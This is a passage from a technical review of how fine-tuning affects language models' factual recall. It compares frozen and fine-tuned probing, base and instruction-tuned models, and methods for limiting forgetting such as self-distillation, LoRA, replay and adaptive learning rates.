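However, fine-tuning on ten facts per relation lowered accuracy from 31.1% to 24.0%, while fine-tuning on 50 raised it to about 44%. Fine-tuning could also lower accuracy on a relation missing from the training data. BERT named the right continent for 25.4% of places before fine-tuning, 80.4% after training on all relations, and 3.6% after training on all relations except continents.

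Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, made a similar comparison with LLaMA-7B, using 5,000 questions for ordinary fine-tuning and 2,000 others for testing. They scored the answers by exact match, which required the output to be the right answer and nothing else, and by a lenient score, which only required the right answer to appear somewhere in the output.

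| LLaMA-7B | Exact match | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, zero-shot | 14.65% | 35.20% |
| Frozen, ten solved examples | 35.05% | 36.75% |
| Fine-tuned | 28.75% | 29.85% |
| Fine-tuned on 2,500 known facts | 33.00% | 33.85% |

Fine-tuning nearly doubled the zero-shot model's exact-match score but lowered its lenient score. The lenient score favours long answers, which have more chances to include the right words. The few-shot result avoids this problem because the frozen model learned from solved examples to answer briefly. With those examples, the frozen model beat the fine-tuned models on both measures.

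Format can have an even larger effect on a score. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) reports scores of 20.8% and 93.9% for the same model on the same civics questions. The lower score came from searching free-form output for an option letter, and the higher one from telling the model to put its letter in a marked box. A comparison of frozen and fine-tuned models can be just as misleading if only one of them has learned to answer in the form the scorer expects.

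### Which facts to train on

Frequency shock cannot explain all the harm. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) compares two training sets with the same answers in the same proportions. Every answer was "USA", "soccer" or "actor", but the questions in one set were about well-known subjects and those in the other were about obscure ones. The test questions all had different answers. The model answered 44.5% of them correctly after training on the well-known subjects and 37.4% after training on the obscure ones.

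Ghosal and colleagues found that training on little-known facts lowered accuracy on ordinary question sets by 5–10% compared with training on better-known ones. On history questions, Mistral-7B scored 68.7% after training on the half it knew best, 59.4% after training on the other half, and 67.4% after training on both.

They attribute the harm to attention. If a model knows little about an obscure actor, the word "occupation" is a better guide to the answer than the actor's name. Training therefore shifts attention from the name to the wording of the question, and the model becomes more likely to give a plausible answer that fits anyone. The shift affects other questions about occupations too. In their theory of a one-layer transformer, the model can get a stored fact wrong when

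attention to the subject ≤ d / S

Here S is the strength with which the model stores the fact, and d is a constant. A fact stored twice as strongly can still be recalled with half as much attention. In this account, the model can lose access to a fact without any change to the weights that store it. Ghosal and colleagues found less attention to the subject in Llama-7B after training on obscure facts, although real fine-tuning can also change the weights that store facts.

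Both fine-tuned models in the controlled test did much better than the frozen model, which scored 20.1%. The frozen model was given no solved examples, so much of the gap may be due to format, and it does not necessarily contradict the T5 result with no shared answers. Without a few-shot score for the frozen model, the test shows which facts are better to train on, but not whether fine-tuning was better than a good prompt.

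Fine-tuning a model on facts it only sometimes gets right can leave it more accurate than fine-tuning it on the facts it knows best. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025, *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*) divided facts about places into five groups according to how often the model completed them correctly before fine-tuning. They then trained Llama 3 8B on 1,920 facts from one group at a time and tested it on facts from all five. Its average accuracy was 57.5% after training on facts it had completed correctly between a quarter and half of the time, 53.9% after training on the best-known group, and 45.5% after training on facts it had never completed correctly.

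More training data didn't help either. Accuracy peaked at 240 examples and was up to 14 points lower at 1,920. These facts came from a narrow range of topics, so 240 is not a general rule.

### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

Developers turn a base model, which has had only pretraining, into an assistant by training it further to follow instructions. Several comparisons suggest that this makes facts harder to recall. Yuan and colleagues found that, when given ten solved examples, the base version of Falcon-180B answered 53.45% of questions correctly and the chat version 49.30%. For Mistral-7B, the scores were 40.75% and 27.20%. In *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) found drops of about six or seven points in Llama 2, from 67% to 60% for the smallest model and from 78% to 72% for the largest.

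In the newest comparison, instruction tuning reduced factual recall in some models but not all. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) describes an entry in a competition to extract facts from models without fine-tuning them or looking anything up. Khalil and Mourad's system for the base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.684 out of 1, compared with 0.568 for their best system using the instruction-tuned version. Because the two systems used different prompts, they also tested a single system on both versions of four models. In that test, instruction tuning lowered the score by 0.085 in each of two Gemma 3 models and by 0.016 in Mistral Nemo, but did not lower it in Gemma 2 27B.

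Khalil and Mourad believe that the Gemma 3 models forgot facts. When asked for the areas of places such as lakes, the base 27B model gave the right answer in at least one of several samples for 95% of questions, and the tuned model did so for 69%. This is weak evidence that the facts were erased, because a tuned model may repeat the same wrong answer while a base model gives several different answers. Zhao and colleagues' measurements of Llama 2 7B suggest that this happens, since the tuned version's samples agreed with its main answer more often, even though that answer was right less often.

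Further training can also improve recall. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, compared instruction-tuned models with versions trained to reason. On multiple-choice questions about medical codes, DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1% and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, scored 77.8%. Telling DeepSeek-V3 to work through the hierarchy of codes before answering raised its score to 71.7%, so it could recall much of what it had missed without any change to its weights. However, medical codes are grouped by topic, so the models may have inferred some answers by ruling out options from the wrong group.

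*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives another reason not to generalise from one family of models. When a prompt contradicted a memorised fact, further training generally made Qwen3 models less likely to rely on memory and Ministral 3 models more likely to do so.

### Choosing by purpose

To measure what a model already knows, a researcher should keep its weights frozen and put a few solved examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning could displace correct answers or teach the model which guesses tend to succeed, and either would change what the researcher is trying to measure. The examples solve most formatting problems, but their answers should vary because they can also bias the model.

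It is better to test each fact with several wordings than with one. With four solved examples, Llama 2 7B averaged 66% across the wordings that Zhao and colleagues tried, but it answered 81% of the facts correctly with at least one of them. The higher figure includes some lucky guesses. A researcher who also trains a probe needs controls for what the probe itself has learned. The base model is better for finding out what pretraining stored, and the instruction-tuned model is better for finding out what users will get.

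When a model doesn't know the answer format, solved examples in the prompt are worth trying first, because they leave the weights unchanged. If they fail, or make every prompt too long, a small amount of fine-tuning is a good choice, as BERT's improvement on bare phrases shows. The training facts should be ones the model already answers correctly at least some of the time, so that it mainly learns the format. The right number of training examples varies, so the researcher should compare the model with its frozen version on known facts during training.

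Fine-tuning is most useful for extracting many facts when the training data contains most of the expected answers in realistic proportions. With closely matched training data, T5's top answer was right more often after fine-tuning than with a few-shot prompt. Its top five answers included the right one for 73.9% of questions after fine-tuning and 57.2% with the prompt, which is valuable if someone will check the candidates. Averaging the fine-tuned model's scores with the frozen model's is likely to help further.

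A few-shot prompt is still the right baseline, since it beat fine-tuning with LLaMA-7B. It is also safer for identifiers and other answers that do not repeat, because fine-tuning cannot help there by teaching the model which answers are common. Some of the extra answers from a fine-tuned model will be educated guesses, so they need checking before they go into a database.

Testing whether a model can use its stored facts to learn something new requires training it. Researchers should first query the frozen model to find out which facts it knows. The training and test sets should then have different subjects but the same possible answers, as when Mehri and Schütze trained a model to label Paris "crab" and then asked it about Munich. If the answers differed too, the model could fail because of range shift even if it had learned the pattern.

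Ordinary fine-tuning can fail to improve a model's recall when another training method succeeds. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on questions about rare facts that it could not answer, then tested it on questions about common facts, involving other relations, that it had also failed to answer. After ordinary fine-tuning, it got 0.96% of the test questions right. After reinforcement learning on the same training facts, in which the model practises on its own attempts and training favours the better ones, it got 10.1% right. The gain probably came from better access to facts the model had already stored.

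## How to adapt a model with less damage to its facts

Most of the damage that fine-tuning does to known facts comes from teaching the model new ones. Fine-tuning that only changes how the model responds, such as its format or tone, should therefore be much safer.

In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large Google model, with LoRA to teach it tones and new facts. They trained it on several hundred short conversations in one of ten tones, such as formal or sarcastic, and another model then matched its replies to the right tones with 96.3% accuracy. But after training on 259 Wikipedia articles about events too recent for its pretraining data, Gemini answered only 11% of questions about them correctly.

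This does not make facts a special kind of content. The researchers estimate that a tone contains about five bits of information, whereas the articles contained hundreds of facts, many of them numerical. In nearly 4,000 further runs, question-and-answer pairs taught facts far better than articles did. Whether the facts described something in the real world or a character for the model to play made little difference.

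### Teaching a task without new facts

Training data for a task often contains facts that the model does not need to learn. Training only some of the model's weights is one way to keep it from learning them. Kaplan and colleagues tried this with the small Qwen model and their usual mixture of known and unknown facts.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on known training facts | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
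|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

When only the attention layers were trained, the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept nearly all of the old ones. Training only the feed-forward layers did as much damage as training the whole model, as we would expect if the feed-forward layers store the facts.

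When the researchers trained smaller groups of weights, however, held-out accuracy depended mainly on how many new facts the model had learned, so attention layers are not inherently safe to train. The model learned 8.6% of the new facts when they trained one of the three feed-forward matrices and 24.2% when they trained the other two, with held-out accuracy at 91.8% and 88.3% respectively.

In the two larger models (seven and eight billion weights), training all the attention weights did not prevent forgetting. The researchers had to limit training to one type of attention matrix to get the same protection. A developer who uses this method should therefore check during training whether the model is learning the unwanted facts. If removing those facts from the data is practical, training all the weights on the remaining data works slightly better.

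### Adding facts with a frozen teacher

Preventing a model from learning is no use to a developer who wants to add facts. For this purpose, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, in which a model trains on new data while a penalty keeps its predictions close to those of an earlier copy of itself. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learns the question format.
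2. Save a copy and freeze it. This copy is the teacher.
3. Continue training the original, now called the student, on known and new facts together, with the penalty added to the usual loss.

In symbols, the student minimises

L = L_task + λ L_distill

L_task is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At each token of the training text, the penalty is

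L_distill = τ² Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

where p(y) is the probability the teacher gives to token y, q(y) is the student's probability, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. Both sets of probabilities come from the models' scores divided by a temperature τ. The researchers set λ to 1 and τ to 0.5, which gives more weight to the most probable tokens.

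An invented example shows how a student can learn a new answer under this penalty. Suppose the teacher gives Bergadena a 60% chance of being in Italy, 30% of being in Spain and 10% of being in Greece, and the new fact places it in Greece. Ordinary training pushes Greece toward 100%. With λ and τ both at 1, the combined loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are halfway between the teacher's and the training answer:

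| | Italy | Spain | Greece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Training answer | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Student with the lowest loss | 30% | 15% | 55% |

The student now answers "Greece", but it still considers Italy twice as likely as Spain, and training stops pushing much sooner.

In the experiment, held-out accuracy fell about 2 points from its peak, to 90.8%, compared with a fall of 15 points in ordinary fine-tuning. The student learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% without the penalty. In the two larger models, held-out accuracy stayed at about 95%, roughly ten points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. The method also helped with "maybe known" facts, but not with weakly known ones.

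Of the teachers tested, a copy saved before any fine-tuning gave the worst retention and slowed the learning of new facts, probably because it made it harder for the student to learn the question format. Applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked almost as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection. The most probable tokens would include the rival answers, such as Italy and Spain.

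Kaplan and colleagues then tried both methods on Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and responses. They used a larger model to judge how often the fine-tuned model's responses were better than reference responses.

| | Preferred responses | Held-out facts at the end | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% | −2.6 points |
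| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | +3.1 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | +4.3 points |

Both methods preserved more facts than ordinary fine-tuning, but the test covered only 229 facts. Self-distillation preserved 13 more facts than ordinary fine-tuning, and the two protective methods differed by only two facts. The preference scores come from 200 instructions, and the untuned model's score varied by two points between evaluations. The results are encouraging, but they do not show which of the two methods is better.

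Self-distillation also takes more compute than ordinary fine-tuning, because a second copy of the model has to process every training example. With a stronger penalty, the model kept more old facts but took much longer to learn new ones.

### Why limits on weight change protected less

A simpler idea is to keep the weights close to their old values. Kaplan and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, each at its best setting.

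| Method | Held-out known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay, which shrinks all weights | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

EWC penalises changes to a weight more heavily if the weight seems important to what the model already knows. A stronger version raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new facts. The comparison is a little unfair to EWC because it should estimate importance from the original training data, which was not available. The researchers used a sample of known facts instead.

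Wang and colleagues had the original data, because they pretrained their models on invented biographies. Even so, EWC only slowed the early forgetting, and the final accuracy on old facts was no higher than without it. Their theory of a one-layer transformer predicts this, since the penalty changes how fast the model adapts to the new data but hardly changes its final state.

The earlier account of interference suggests why. A small change along a direction that old and new keys share can do more harm than a large change elsewhere, but a limit on the total size of the change ignores direction. Self-distillation limits changes in the scores of competing answers, where the harm appears. Its penalty applies only to the training examples, which don't include the held-out facts, but overlapping keys presumably spread the protection to those facts just as they spread the damage.

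Limiting updates to a low rank does not solve the problem either. In the earlier formula, the update for one new fact is an answer vector multiplied by a key. The product is a rank-one matrix, so even a rank-one LoRA update can make that change. Kaplan and colleagues also found that LoRA retained slightly more at rank 64 than at rank 16, though we would expect the opposite if a tighter limit gave more protection.

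### When LoRA forgets less

LoRA reduces forgetting much more in some other experiments. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes BERT models that learned several language tasks in turn, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Average forgetting was 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. Despite forgetting less, the LoRA models ended with lower average accuracy (59.5% against 64.5%), so they must have learned the tasks less well in the first place.

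Biderman and colleagues described this pattern in the title of their 2024 paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. A fair comparison therefore has to account for how much each model learned. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports such a comparison on GPT-2, using the same optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) as in pretraining. When each method used the learning rate at which it learned best, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning. But across a range of learning rates, there was always a version of full fine-tuning that learned more and forgot less than LoRA.

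The most direct evidence on facts comes from *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), in which Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the answers to questions it had got wrong. On a general-knowledge test, full fine-tuning and LoRA each taught it 168 new answers. It lost 21.4% of its previously correct answers with full fine-tuning and 20.1% with LoRA. On medical questions, the two methods again taught it about the same amount, but it lost slightly more with LoRA (50.4%) than with full fine-tuning (46.5%).

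A penalty on the most sensitive weights can improve LoRA. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that this recovered about four points of performance on the model's original abilities, although stronger penalties slowed or reduced learning. LoRA is still a good choice for saving memory or for making a change that a developer can later remove, but it should not be the only protection for old facts.

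### Mixing known facts with new ones

Adding familiar facts to the training data can remind a model of what it knows, and this was the best strategy Pletenev and colleagues tried in their LoRA experiments. They also counted every fact that moved up or down a category, such as from highly known to maybe known. After Llama learned ten new facts, 24.5% of the tracked facts had moved down. With ten known facts added for each new one, 15.8% moved down, and the share that moved up rose from 2.1% to 6.8%.

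But adding ten known facts for each new one did not always help. With 500 new facts, it slightly increased the downward moves, from 19.5% to 21.3%. With 3,000, it reduced them from 23.5% to 14.9%, but the model learned only 48% of the new facts instead of 98%, so some of the improvement probably came from learning less.

The trained models also did worse on tests outside the tracked facts. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, dropped significantly when the researchers added ten known facts, or ten rewordings, for each new one. Scores also fell on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The original model declined to answer about 15% of the tracked questions, but the versions trained on ten or more new facts almost never did.

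The extra examples may have caused some of this harm. Training always lasted ten passes, so adding ten examples for each new fact meant about eleven times as many updates. Pletenev and colleagues did not test whether stopping earlier would have helped. Mixing in known facts is not enough in other settings either. In the ordinary run of Kaplan and colleagues, half the facts were already known, and held-out accuracy still fell.

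### Varying the examples

How a developer words new facts can matter more than the training method. O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another. In one set of runs, they repeated each fact as the same statement in two formats. In another, they used 24 different examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in a particular situation and contrasts with common belief.

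The model's 1% score on questions about earlier facts, mentioned above, came from the runs with repeated statements. The model scored 46% in the runs with varied examples. A second set of invented facts gave similar results, 2.9% and 36.8%.

A further experiment by O'Neill and colleagues counts against the natural explanation that varied examples store a fact more firmly. They taught a model one fact and then ten more, choosing the form of training separately for the first fact and the later ones. The table shows how many questions about the first fact the model still answered correctly.

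| How the model learned the first fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varying the later examples raised retention by 37.6 points on average (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Varying the examples of the first fact made no clear difference. A developer therefore cannot protect a new fact just by teaching it well, because retention depends on how later training is done.

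It is less clear why varied examples help. Repeating one sentence 24 times changed the weights more than training on 24 different examples, and the researchers did not control for the size of the change. Some of the benefit may therefore come from smaller updates, which could be tested by comparing updates of equal size. Varied examples also did not prevent wider damage, since the model still did worse on general questions.

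The researchers also tried distillation, with 13–31% retention depending on the version. Their teacher model had the new fact in its prompt, and the student learned the fact by imitating the teacher. This result does not contradict the success of Kaplan and colleagues, who used self-distillation, in which the teacher lacks the new facts and only limits how much the student changes.

A penalty that made successive LoRA updates more nearly perpendicular did not clearly help. The updates already barely overlapped, so the penalty had little overlap to remove. Even perpendicular updates can disturb an old fact if its key partly overlaps with each of them.

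### Replaying old text

Replaying some of the original training text protects old facts more directly. Wang and colleagues tested this by pretraining a model with half a billion weights on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then training it on 20,000 new ones. They scored the first token of each answer.

| Training data | Accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|
| New biographies only | 25.2% |
| 10% replay, covering all the old people | 94.2% |
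| 10% replay, covering half the old people | 82.8% |
| 10% replay, written by the model | 63–68% |

Replaying a small share of old text was enough, and it worked better when the text covered more people. People left out of the replay also seem to have benefited. If the model scored about 94% on the half that was replayed, it must have scored about 71% on the other half, far above the 25% without replay. This fits the evidence that training on some old facts can make others accessible again. Whole answers were harder to preserve, and in the best of these runs 78% were exactly right.

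Developers rarely have the original data for a model that someone else pretrained, so they may have to generate replay text with the model itself. Wang and colleagues propose STOC, which selects the stretches of new text that receive the most attention and has the original model continue them. With 10% replay, STOC preserved 64.7% of the old answers, compared with 62.6% for an earlier method that starts from special tokens. Also freezing the lower half of the layers raised STOC's figure to 68.4%. Generated text can contain false statements and omit many facts, which probably explains why it protects old knowledge less well than real text does.

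Generated replay also helped when models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights were trained on a billion tokens of legal text. The smaller model scored 40.2% on the non-law parts of MMLU with STOC and 22.5% without replay, which is no better than guessing among four options.

### Adjusting the learning rate

Lowering the learning rate makes each update smaller, but it can also stop a model from learning enough. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, propose a schedule called FINCH that takes smaller steps only when the training loss is high. They prove that, for small steps and under certain smoothness conditions, the damage from one step is at most about

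C η √L

where η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch of training examples, and C is a constant. Ordinary fine-tuning starts with a high loss, so this limit is highest early on. FINCH keeps it roughly constant by setting

η = η₀ / √L

up to a fixed maximum. If a loss of 1 gives a learning rate of η₀, a loss of 4 gives half that rate and a loss of 0.25 gives twice the rate.

The researchers taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors and tested it with multiple-choice questions. They also measured the average change on four general benchmarks covering common sense, knowledge and instruction following.

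| Method | Accuracy on new facts | General benchmarks | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5% | – | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 points | −13.9 points |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 points | −16.4 points |
| Small fixed learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 points | – |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 points | −2.6 points |

FINCH taught the model about as much as ordinary fine-tuning and did far less damage. On Llama-3-8B, it lowered scores on the general benchmarks by 1.2 points, compared with 9.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. It needs no old data or second model, but a developer still has to search for a good value of η₀.

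The proof gives only an upper limit on the damage and doesn't account for which old facts overlap with the new ones. Two batches with the same loss would get the same learning rate even if one contained place-like names and the other random identifiers. Prashant and colleagues measured benchmark scores rather than the loss of individual known facts. FINCH would be a stronger candidate for protecting facts if it did well on the held-out test that Kaplan and colleagues used.

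### Leaving the fact in the prompt

A developer can also leave the weights alone and supply new facts in the prompt. O'Neill and colleagues used this as a ceiling for their experiments. The unchanged Qwen3-4B answered 91% of questions correctly with the relevant fact in the prompt and 4% without it. These figures come from lenient grading, which accepted an answer that stated the fact even if it did not properly answer the question.

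Strict grading gives a better comparison with fine-tuning. The unchanged model, with invented facts in its prompt, scored 83.3% on questions that required applying a fact or combining it with other knowledge. After learning twenty facts from varied examples, the fine-tuned model scored 45.6% on the same kinds of question about the first nineteen. Adding the facts to its prompt raised its score to 77.4%.

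Putting facts in the prompt therefore worked much better here than training them into the weights, and it cannot erase anything the model has stored. But the researchers always supplied the right fact. In practice, a system has to find that fact among many others, which adds delay, and related but irrelevant search results may mislead the model. Long prompts also make every answer more expensive. Fine-tuning makes more sense when there is no external source to search, or when the model needs the same information so often that supplying it each time is too expensive.

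The comparisons of forgetting in this section all used models with at most eight billion weights. The sequential experiment added only twenty facts, far fewer than a developer might add over years of updates. Nobody has yet tested self-distillation, varied examples and an adaptive learning rate together.
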